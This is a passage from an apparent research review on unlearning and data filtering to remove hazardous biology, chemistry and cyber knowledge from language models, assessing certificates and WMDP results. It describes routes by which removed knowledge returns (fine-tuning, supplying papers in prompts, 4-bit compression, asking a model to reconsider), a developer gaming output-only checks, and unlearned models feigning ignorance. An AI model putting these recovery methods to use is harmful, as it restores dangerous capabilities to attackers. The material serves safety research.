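A developer who cannot prove removal might produce several unlearned models and try to pick the one closest to a retrained model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied whether this is possible without a retrained model for comparison. They call a successful result a certificate, but it comes from an experimental test and has no ε or δ.

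Yang and Yeung trained nine small open language models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds for each, for a total of 45 cases. In each case, the model learned eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They also trained a reference model for each case that never saw the facts to be forgotten. They then applied several unlearning methods, which produced 820 candidates to judge.

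Their original test had three parts. The candidate had to show no sign of knowing the forgotten facts when they were reworded, and it had to predict the retained facts well. After relearning the forgotten facts, it also had to behave like the model from before the unlearning, which was meant to expose lasting damage. They fixed the pass marks for the second and third parts in advance.

The reference model passed all three parts of the test in only one of 45 cases because the pass marks were too strict. Even the model before unlearning, which had been trained on the retained facts, met the standard for predicting them in only four cases. Without the reference models, Yang and Yeung might have wrongly concluded that the unlearning methods were failing.

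They also retrained some reference models several times, and the results varied. Two of the retrained models could easily differ by a factor of 2.5 in the probability they assigned to the same forgotten fact, and by a factor of about 19 in the most variable model family. A single retrained model is therefore an imprecise standard, even for someone who can afford to train one.

Yang and Yeung then set new pass marks based on how the reference models performed and how much they varied. This time 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of those, 29 came from the most variable family, where the test was most lenient. With the strictest tolerance for every family, only four passed. The new test also needs retrained models to set its pass marks, so it doesn't solve the original problem.

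A developer who wants to cheat can also sometimes pass checks that rely only on a model's answers. Yang and Yeung took models that still contained the facts meant to be removed and lowered the scores of the correct answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 cases, the models passed every check of this kind. A relearning test would have exposed them, because the knowledge was still there.

They also prove a limit on what such tests can do. Suppose two situations look identical to the tester, but in only one of them could a model infer the forgotten fact from the retained data. Retraining would restore knowledge of the fact in that situation but not in the other, so the tester can't tell how much forgetting to demand. Under some further assumptions, the tester can choose correctly only if the visible information determines the retrained model's level of knowledge.

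This happened with TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. A retrained model assigned much higher probability to the forgotten answers than to answers to entirely new questions, apparently because the forgotten answers were predictable from the style of the rest. The test required the forgotten answers to be as improbable as the new ones, and it rejected every candidate.

### Training data written by another model

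Reinforcement learning already makes the forget set hard to separate from the retain set, because the model learns from its own attempts. The same problem arises when another model wrote some of the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset paper on how language models memorise facts, credits much of the recent progress in language models to training data generated by earlier models. Yu and colleagues used such data on a small scale in their experiments, where GPT-4o wrote the refusals and rewrote the mathematics solutions.

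Suppose an older model learned from a paper on a dangerous virus and then wrote a million practice questions for a newer model. The developer of the newer model must now remove the paper. "Retrained without it" could mean at least three things.

The developer could delete the paper and keep the questions. This fits the usual definition, because the questions are separate items in the training set. But some of the questions may contain information from the paper, and the newer model could learn it from them. A certificate with ε = 0 would still be correct, since the retrained model would have learned from the same questions.

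Deleting everything the older model wrote would close that route, but it would also remove much harmless material. The retrained model might be much worse at mathematics or following instructions, and an unlearned model that matched it would be too.

The third possibility is to ask what would have happened if the paper had never existed. The older model would have trained without it and written slightly different questions, and the newer model would have learned from those. This comes closest to what Cao and Yang meant by forgetting the data's whole lineage. To certify removal in this sense, the developer would have to bound how much the paper changed the older model, how much that changed the questions, and how much the changed questions affected the newer model. None of the certificates described so far covers such a chain.

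The difference between these readings may be small for one person's record, because a single record probably has little effect on a million questions. It could be large for a whole subject such as virology, which the older model may have written about at length. The developer may be unable to find out, because the older model often belongs to another company that doesn't publish its training data.

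## Would matching a retrained model remove the hazardous knowledge?

A model that matches one retrained without the forget set lacks hazardous knowledge only if the retrained model lacks it too. Certified removal limits the influence of particular documents, but a model can learn the same subject from other documents, infer it from harmless ones, or read about it in a prompt. Even if a developer overcame every obstacle described so far and certified the removal of a forget set from a large language model, the model's safety would depend on what the retrained model could still do.

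### What the certificate would guarantee

Take any test of a dangerous capability, and let p be the probability that the reference model passes it. By the (ε, δ) definition, the unlearned model passes with probability at most

e^ε · p + δ.

The test can include further training, such as an attacker fine-tuning the model on biology papers before questioning it. If the papers, settings and random numbers are fixed, the starting model determines whether the fine-tuned model passes. The definition covers any set of models, including those that would pass after fine-tuning, so the same limit applies. Averaging over the attacker's random choices doesn't change that limit.

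Fine-tuning often brings back knowledge that a developer seemed to have removed. A certificate would be attractive because it would cover every attack on the released weights, including fine-tuning, unless the attacker also had a copy of the original model.

With p = 0.02 and a negligible δ, the limit is about 0.054 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the formula gives 440, which is no limit at all on a probability. The definition works in both directions, so it also sets a minimum:

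| Reference model passes | Unlearned model passes, ε = 0.1 | Unlearned model passes, ε = 1 | Unlearned model passes, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8–2.2% | 0.7–5.4% | almost anything |
| 50% | 45–55% | 18–82% | almost anything |
| 90% | 89–91% | 73–96% | almost anything |

The bottom row is the difficult case. If a retrained model would usually pass the test, a strong certificate proves that the unlearned model usually passes it too, and the certificate gives no more assurance than p does.

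An attacker who tries a thousand approaches needs only one to work, so p has to be the probability that at least one of them works on the reference model. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that p is below 2%, a tester would need to retrain about 150 models and find that none of the approaches works on any of them.

### What models know when they never saw the documents

Some researchers have trained models close to the reference model by filtering a subject out of the pretraining text and training from scratch on the rest. If the forget set is whatever the filter removed, the result is more or less a retrained model.

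In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous documents out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They collected technical terms from 24,453 papers related to the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to restore some of the documents flagged in the final stage. Even using the classifier in both stages added less than 1% to the training compute.

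Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the choices.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
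| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the first test, though some of that may be skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. It did no better than chance on the second test. The unfiltered model was also weak at biology, since its developers stopped training once it reached 50% on the original questions. The filtered model's results are therefore little evidence of what knowledge a filtered frontier model would have.

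Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of its lead over random guessing. Its scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

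Filtering can be more precise than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers filtered out medical content as a stand-in. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and they kept their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine.

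The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging. But p depends on the filtered model's absolute ability, and the filtered models also got better at medical text with size, only more slowly.

Companies already filter their data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, a researcher behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained to the magazine that companies reveal very little about how they train their models.

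### Why some of the knowledge survives

One reason is that filters miss some relevant text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which quoted a little French, and that the model learned basic French from those quotations. A filter for documents about French would have kept most of the documents that contained them.

A filter's quality is also hard to judge in advance. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on documents they had a language model write. The most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to recheck what one that needed less had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect the reason is that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

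Even with a perfect classifier, somebody would have to decide which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse without having learned from unlicensed Disney artwork, because people photograph him at Disney World. To be sure of removing Spiderman, somebody could delete everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue, but the model would lose much else as well.

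The other reason is that a model can infer removed knowledge from what it retains. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe a model that identifies a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If the developer removes tigers, the model still retains "big" and "striped" for zebras and "cat" for cats, which is all it requires to reconstruct the tiger. They think a model could reconstruct knowledge of explosives from school chemistry in the same way.

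The best measurements of how much a model infers come from biology. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins, and scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

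Between the smallest model and the largest, the score rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so models that had seen no viral proteins still got about 36% of the improvement, although the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%). Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, raised its viral score from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, or 33% on a separate set of tests.

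However, when Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those families. They hadn't learned much about one family from the others. So models can infer some hazardous knowledge from harmless data, but only a limited amount, at least at this size.

Enlarging the forget set to include more of the hazardous knowledge makes removal harder to certify. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42 million of 500 million pretraining documents. Zou and colleagues' proof for linear models covers forget sets up to about the cube root of the dataset's size, which would be about 800 documents here.

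### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning". Language models can learn a task from a description, so a model that never saw the word "bomb" in training may still reason about one if the user describes its properties. Shumailov and colleagues stress that this applies even to exact unlearning, since a retrained model can learn from a prompt as well as any other model. Their paper is an argument and contains no experiments.

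O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. In the inequality, p is therefore low when the model has to answer from memory and high when it is given the abstract.

It's unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. For a model behind an online service, it may even be useful, because the company could give trusted researchers a database of sensitive papers and keep everyone else out. But a capable model can do more with a paper than a novice can, such as explaining it or combining it with others, and a test whose answer appears in the paper's abstract doesn't measure that.

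Filtering worked better when combined with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answer even when the prompt contained it. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

A safety certificate could allow the developer to add circuit breaking after a certified removal, even though circuit breaking trains on the same sort of text that the developer has just removed. A privacy certificate would have to forbid this step, because training on such text would defeat the purpose of a person's request to erase their data. For safety, the inequality still holds after any procedure that the developer applies equally to both models. The same limit therefore applies after circuit breaking, with p now standing for the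 chance that the reference model passes after the same treatment.

### Teaching the subject again

An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing subject. Against this attack, the certificate guarantees only that the unlearned model would be about as hard to teach as a retrained one.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were fairly resistant to learning the hazardous knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, the models were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge.

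Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add little difficulty for anyone who can already run a hundred. They think the obstacle is the data, since WMDP's datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy for it. That seems right for secret or scattered knowledge. It is less reassuring for anything already in published papers, and it hardly applies to protein models, because the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest protein model for under $80.

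Larger models might be harder to reteach, but the evidence conflicts. The larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining data to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed a smaller share. Their filtered models were still harder to reteach than an unlearned one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the best filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model.

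In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) doubt that the missing data explains the resistance at all. They prove that even if a model contains no information about the excluded data, there is no guaranteed minimum number of fine-tuning steps needed to teach it the subject. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds, because many different parameter settings can produce the same function.

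They also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After an easy change that left its answers the same, the filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model (69.3% against 68.9%). It still did worse on questions held back from training (54% against 60%). The runs were short, at 293 steps with three repetitions, so the data don't fully support the claim that filtering may give little or no resistance. But an attacker can make the same kind of change, so p has to allow for it.

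An (ε, δ) certificate guarantees more than the absence of information because it covers the model's parameters. It would rule out an unlearned model that could learn the hazardous knowledge much faster than the retrained reference model, but it does not guarantee that the reference model would learn it slowly.

Developers may be able to do better than a retrained model. *DETER* (2026) describes adding training steps to pretraining that use the medical text that filtering would remove to push the model away from the subject. In a model with 113 million parameters, these steps made later fine-tuning harder even without filtering, and combining them with filtering gave the best trade-off with general ability. Such a model is deliberately different from one that never saw the text, so certifying its similarity to a retrained model would be the wrong goal.

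### Guarantees for more than a list of records

Several researchers have tried to widen the guarantee. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) lets a developer change one part of many examples at once, such as a home address in every record or a batch of wrong labels. It estimates the parameters that training on the corrected data would have produced. For certification, it uses the same kind of noise as Guo and colleagues.

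The method treats each example as a fixed list of features. This suits a table of customers, but knowledge of virology isn't confined to one feature that a developer could remove. Even if a developer blanked out the name of a virus wherever it appears, the surrounding sentences would still describe the virus.

Data on a dangerous subject also tends to differ from the rest of the data, which affects how long removal takes. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) studies methods like that of Neel and colleagues, which train further on the retain set and then add noise. If the forget set resembles the rest of the data, the developer can remove a fixed share of the data, however many parameters the model has. This is far more than a cube root, but the result assumes a loss with a single minimum and, for the main results,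 strong convexity.

If the forget set is unusual, removing even one example can be slower than retraining. Suppose a model learns the mean of 100 numbers, of which 99 are 1 and the last is 1,000,001. It ends up at 10,001. Without the last number the mean is 1, and retraining from 0 starts much closer to that than removal from 10,001 does.

Allouah and colleagues solve this by changing the original training. At every step, the developer discards the largest and smallest gradients for each parameter and averages the rest, so that no small group of examples can change the model much. In a test on linear regression with 1,000 examples, removal without this precaution took up to ten times as long. The precaution can't help a model already trained in the usual way. For a subject that fills 8% of the documents, the developer would also have to discard roughly the top and bottom 8% of the gradients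 for every parameter. A language model trained this way would probably fail to learn many rare but harmless facts.

Distributional unlearning comes closest to removing a subject. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) describes the unwanted subject by a probability distribution p₁, which says how likely each possible text is, and the material worth keeping by another, p₂. The developer deletes documents until the distribution p of the remaining data satisfies

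KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. The first condition requires the edited data to predict the unwanted subject poorly, and the second requires it to still predict everything else well. This ε is unrelated to the ε in certified removal.

For example, suppose each document has a single score, and all three distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Unwanted documents centre on 0 and wanted ones on 4. The divergence between two distributions is then half the squared distance between their centres. If the full dataset centres on 2, its divergence from each of the other two is 2. Deleting documents until its centre moves to 3 raises its divergence from the unwanted distribution to 4.5 and lowers its divergence from the wanted one to 0.5.

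The choice of which documents to delete matters. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, warn that deleting a random part of the unwanted domain may give no guarantee about the domain as a whole. They restate the definition of unlearning as a hypothesis test and prove rules for unwanted domains made up of several distinct clusters. That structure seems to fit virology better than a single bell curve does.

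These definitions would give a regulator a principled way to choose a forget set. But they describe the edited data, and somebody still has to produce a model that matches it, by retraining or by certified removal. A large divergence also doesn't show that a model can't work out the subject from the remaining data, which in the tiger example might contain no tigers.

### Does removal still lower the risk?

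Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and preventing outputs are different goals, so achieving one doesn't ensure the other. Suppose a developer retrains a model without a certain person's records. A user who enters the person's age and address may still get a good guess about their health, because the model has learned from similar people. The retraining does resolve a complaint that the person never consented to the use of their data. With weapons, the only concern is what the model outputs, so it doesn't matter whether a particular paper was in the training set.

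They allow that removal could make such outputs less likely, but say that nobody can guarantee this in general. The filtering experiments mostly support the first point, since removing the right text lowered the scores, sometimes to chance, and did little other harm. Reducing p is worthwhile even if p never reaches zero, and a developer with a valid certificate and a small ε could claim most of that reduction without retraining.

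The benefit is probably greatest for precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering works for technical biology but not for toxic language, which takes no special knowledge to produce. The benefit is also greatest against people who can't fine-tune a model or wouldn't know which papers to give it.

The case for filtering is much weaker against a skilled attacker who has the weights. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien says that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. O'Brien argues that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models become more capable. Anthropic likewise warns that some dangerous abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

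Whether they are right depends on how fast models get better at inferring missing knowledge. The largest filtered language model with a published size in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters and scores 43% on a general knowledge test. Nobody has published a measurement of p for a model that reasons as well as today's best models.

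## What do current methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge show?

Most attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from an existing language model train it a little more to make it do badly on questions about the subject, then test it. The best methods lower its score on hazardous questions to near chance while preserving most of its general knowledge. None of them has an (ε, δ) certificate, and with many of them the knowledge comes back after further training or when somebody just asks the model to reconsider.

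### The WMDP questions

The standard test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

The test questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, because publishing questions about real weapons knowledge would spread it. They cover material that is closely related to that knowledge or that someone would need to learn first. A model that fails the test could still provide more dangerous information than the questions cover, and passing doesn't mean it would be useful to someone working in a laboratory.

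WMDP also includes papers and other documents to use in unlearning. Researchers call these the forget set, but they are samples of writing on a subject, not a record of a particular model's training data, and the model may never have seen some of the papers.

### How the main methods work

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses:

forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on harmless text, and λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

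Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the hazardous text, which can fall without limit. It keeps pushing a word's probability down strongly even when the model already gives the word almost zero probability. Yin, Liu and colleagues found in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) that without a retain loss, the model's general abilities collapse within tens of steps.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. For each hazardous passage, its forget loss is

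(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to the passage, p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β is a constant chosen by the developer. The push on the passage's log-probability is 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β. This is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks towards zero as p falls. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.18 once the passage is ten billion times less likely than it was originally. In a 100-token passage, that only requires each token to become about 21% less likely.

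Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while the activations for ordinary text stay near their original values. The later layers then receive little usable information from hazardous text.

Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation. None of the three methods is designed to reproduce the model that retraining without the hazardous data would produce.

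### Scores close to guessing

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) applied these methods to two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, another test with four answer choices per question.

| Version of the model | Biology hazards | Biology hazards, asked to reconsider | General knowledge | General knowledge, after a conversation about biology |
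|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 24.8% | 24.9% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 25.4% | 52.8% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 23.0% |

Every method passed the usual test, shown in the first column of scores. But gradient ascent and NPO also destroyed nearly all of the model's general knowledge, even with a retain loss. Only RMU lowered the biology score while preserving the model's general knowledge.

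A model that scores 25% may not be unsure of the answers, since it could be choosing the same letter every time. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the hazardous questions. Models unlearned by gradient-ascent methods chose it often, which looked like honest ignorance. But they still chose the fifth option when the researchers changed its text to "I like the weather in California". When the option appeared in random positions, the models chose it about as often as expected by chance.

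RMU's results also vary between studies. On Zephyr 7B, Pan and Wang measured 32.1% on hazardous biology and 54.3% on general knowledge, the latter about one point below the original model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU on the same model gave 40.9% on hazardous biology and reduced general knowledge from 60.8% to 42.4%. The choice of general questions may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues concentrated on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where side effects are more likely. Yu and colleagues showed that, for local methods, the order in which a model learned its data can also matter.

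Wang and colleagues propose a method that inserts small extra modules into the model and limits them to changes that barely affect how it processes harmless text. On Yi 34B, the largest model in their tests, it reduced the biology score from 75.3% to 45.2%, while general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%. RMU reduced the two scores to 51.2% and 70.6%. Both methods preserved Yi 34B's general knowledge, but the model kept at least 40% of its lead over guessing on the hazardous questions.

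### Asking the model to reconsider

Pan and Wang asked each model a question, then asked it to reconsider without telling it whether its answer was right. The accuracy of the NPO version of Llama rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, and to 52.8% if it had been trained with a retain loss. In another test, they told the model when it was wrong and removed the answer it had chosen. The NPO version then chose correctly among the remaining three answers 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

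Pan and Wang suggest that the request to reconsider starts reasoning that gets around shallow suppression. The request may also simply stop the model from defaulting to one letter. Either way, the model could not have recovered unless it had retained much of the biology knowledge. Zephyr recovered less. Its NPO version stayed at 25.1% without a retain loss and rose to 36.6% with one.

Stronger unlearning reduced the recovery, but the models also stopped changing their answers at all, so they would pass this test regardless of what knowledge they retained.

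Longer conversations had a smaller effect. Pan and Wang first asked the model several other questions and corrected its mistakes. This raised the biology score of one NPO version of Llama from 25.8% to 33.0%, and questions about sociology raised it just as much. The model's general knowledge score also rose, from 28.4% to as much as 36.9%, so the biology gain came partly from repairing general damage to the model.

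RMU held up in all these tests, but a hazardous topic seems to disrupt the model's handling of everything that follows in the conversation. After a conversation about hazardous biology, the RMU version of Llama scored 23.0% on general knowledge, down from 55.2%. After a conversation about sociology, it scored about 61%. A model that had never been trained on the biology papers would have no reason to do worse on history and law questions after someone mentioned a virus.

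Gu and colleagues rated RMU the best overall of the nine methods they tested, but found that it can make a model produce fabricated information about the removed subject. When asked about a painkiller that its maker had withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model produced a fabricated description of the drug, and the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens.

### Compression to 4 bits

People who run open models often compress them by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, cite an earlier study in which this rounding restored as much as 83% of the forgotten knowledge. They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. For the methods they tested, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring levels, so nearly every weight rounds to the same level as it did before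 unlearning.

That explanation seems incomplete. If the weights are spread evenly between the levels, about one in every 47 to 828 crosses to the next level and moves by the whole gap. Rounding therefore preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise, so compression should sometimes, but not always, undo unlearning.

Compression does not appear to undo unlearning systematically. Sadhu and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, not including RMU, on the three WMDP subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, compression raised the hazard score in nine of the 18 cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in five. The largest rise for that model was from 26% to 31%. The worst case was on Qwen 3 8B, where a cybersecurity score rose from 27.0% to 40.3%.

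Their own method changes only a small part of the network and moves each changed weight far enough to reach a new level. On Llama, the biology score fell from 43% to 39% after compression, and the general knowledge score was 57%, compared with 60% originally. The unlearning survived compression in every WMDP test of this method, but 39% is well above guessing.

### Further training

By 2024, researchers had shown that a small amount of fine-tuning could restore unlearned knowledge, and soon afterwards that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text could sometimes restore it. Others have since designed unlearning methods to resist this. Yin and colleagues tested 14 methods, including seven variants of NPO meant to be more robust.

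One study fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few of the forgotten answers from TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, and tested it on the others. It scored the replies by ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the wording matches the true answer. Lower scores mean better unlearning. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the average over the 14 methods was 0.30 after training on one example and 0.41 after training on 20. The seven robust variants of NPO also averaged 0.41, which was worse than plain NPO at 0.35.

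These scores probably overstate how many facts came back. Wang and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of about 0.40 for a larger Llama model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. Many of the invented biographies follow the same pattern, so a model can match much of the wording without having learned the facts. The fair comparison would be with a retrained model that had been fine-tuned on the same 20 examples.

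Filtered pretraining gives better evidence about whether unlearning removes knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered model learned medicine much more slowly than an unlearned model recovered it. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the two models should have been about equally slow.

### Why a low score is not a certificate

Unlike an (ε, δ) certificate, which covers every test, a WMDP score covers only one, and the result of one test can imply little about the result of another. The NPO version of Llama, for example, scores 25% when first asked and 48% when asked again, and although both scores are correct, nobody could have worked out the second from the first.

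More tests help, but they cannot cover every language someone might ask in, every way of compressing the model or every text someone might train it on. A proof avoids this problem because it is based on how the developer produced the model rather than on how the model behaved.

Inspecting a model's internals is also only a test. Sadhu and colleagues measured how far unlearning had changed the parts of the network that produced the hazardous answers. A score of 0 means those parts are intact, and a score of about 1 means they no longer work as before. One method that redirects the model's answers scored only 0.04 on biology, which is good evidence that the knowledge was still there. A high score is harder to interpret, because the highest for Llama on biology, 1.43, came from a version that had also lost most of its general knowledge.

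Tests can disprove a certificate much more easily than they can establish one. If an RMU model always loses its general knowledge after a conversation about biology, and a retrained model does so at most 1% of the time, then with a negligible δ, e^ε must be at least 100, so ε is at least 4.6. A claim that ε = 1 would be false, however low the model's WMDP score. Audits based on membership inference use the same reasoning.

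A removal certificate doesn't imply a low score on tests of hazardous knowledge, since even the most strictly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored above chance on the multiple-choice questions. A developer who pushes an unlearned model's score down to chance, 25%, may be making it less like a model retrained without the hazardous data.

### A bound on relearning

The closest thing to a theorem for these methods is a condition that Yin and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers a whole class of attackers but only one measure of what the model knows.

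The margin is the log-probability of the right token minus that of the most likely wrong one, measured at the most uncertain point in an answer. A model with 1 billion parameters that had never seen the invented authors had an average margin of −4.0, which corresponds to a wrong token about 55 times as likely as the right one. The 14 unlearning methods left margins between −2.3 and −0.1, so the right token was still much closer in probability to the wrong one than in the model that had never seen them. In 41 of 42 cases across three model sizes, the margin stayed above that of the model that had never seen the facts.

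NPO's formula suggests why unlearning reaches a limit. NPO lowers a passage's probability more weakly as the passage becomes unlikely, while the retain loss keeps raising the probability of words that the hazardous and harmless texts share. Training settles where these two effects balance, and more of the same training doesn't change the result. Yin and colleagues have no such derivation for gradient ascent with a retain loss or for RMU, so they assume that those methods have a similar limit and check this by measurement.

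The proposed remedy adds a loss that lowers the margin until it is below that of the model that never saw the facts. After an attacker trained on 20 examples, the average ROUGE-L was 0.18 with the added loss and 0.41 without it. However, the score for retained abilities on TOFU fell by more than half, from 0.27 to 0.11. The protection could also weaken as the attacker trained on more examples. The RMU model with the added loss scored 0.03 after 20 examples but 0.32 after 100.

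The theorem limits how far an attacker can raise the margin again. Let the gap be the model's margin minus that of the model that never saw the facts, so a negative gap is good. If an attacker takes N training steps, none longer than s, then

gap after ≤ gap before + NsG + ½Ns²L + c.

G is the fastest the margin can rise as the weights move, L limits how quickly that rate can change, and c is a small correction, below 0.1 here. If the gap starts far enough below zero, no attacker with N such steps can bring it back to zero, whatever text they train on.

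Yin and colleagues checked the bound during a 20-step attack on three models, each of which had gone through a different unlearning method and then the extra training. One of these methods, UNDIAL, trains a model to imitate a flattened version of its own predictions.

| Original method | Gap before the attack | Measured rise | Rise the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | −91 | 102 | 12,641 |
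| NPO | −4.0 | 7.2 | 335 |
| UNDIAL | +1.8 | 1.0 | 53 |

The bound held in all three cases, but it was far too loose to protect any of the models. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the condition "does not fire at worst-case constants". The last column also uses only the largest values of G and L that occurred during these attacks, and the true worst case could be higher.

A tighter proof might not help much. In the first two rows, the measured rise is larger than the model's starting depth below zero, so the attack seems to have brought the margin back above zero. The comparison is rough, because the measured rise comes from a smaller set of questions. But if it is right, no correct bound could have certified these models against this attack.

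Even if the condition held, it would cover only the margin on a chosen set of questions, and only attackers who change the weights. It also requires the margin of a model that never saw the facts. A developer can easily get this margin for facts about invented authors, which the developer adds in fine-tuning, but not for facts about virology.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues argue in a June 2026 position paper that "unlearning" should be reserved for claims measured against retraining. Their best argument is that a model can stop giving the answers it learned from some data but keep the abilities it gained from that data. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and now has to make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses those problems, it passes a test of its answers but keeps the better reasoning it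 learned from the solutions. Only a comparison with a model that never saw the solutions would reveal this. Similarly, a model might fail every WMDP question and still be good at finding faults in a virology experiment, because it learned that skill from the same papers it learned the answers from.

They also give arguments against their own position. In many uses, the main risk is that a user can get the information out of the model. Nobody can afford to retrain the largest models, and developers can do little with a standard that nobody can measure. A retrained model may not be what anyone wants either, because it can still answer from other documents or make something up. Gu and colleagues, for example, want an unlearned model to admit consistently that it doesn't know, and they trained an RMU model to do this.

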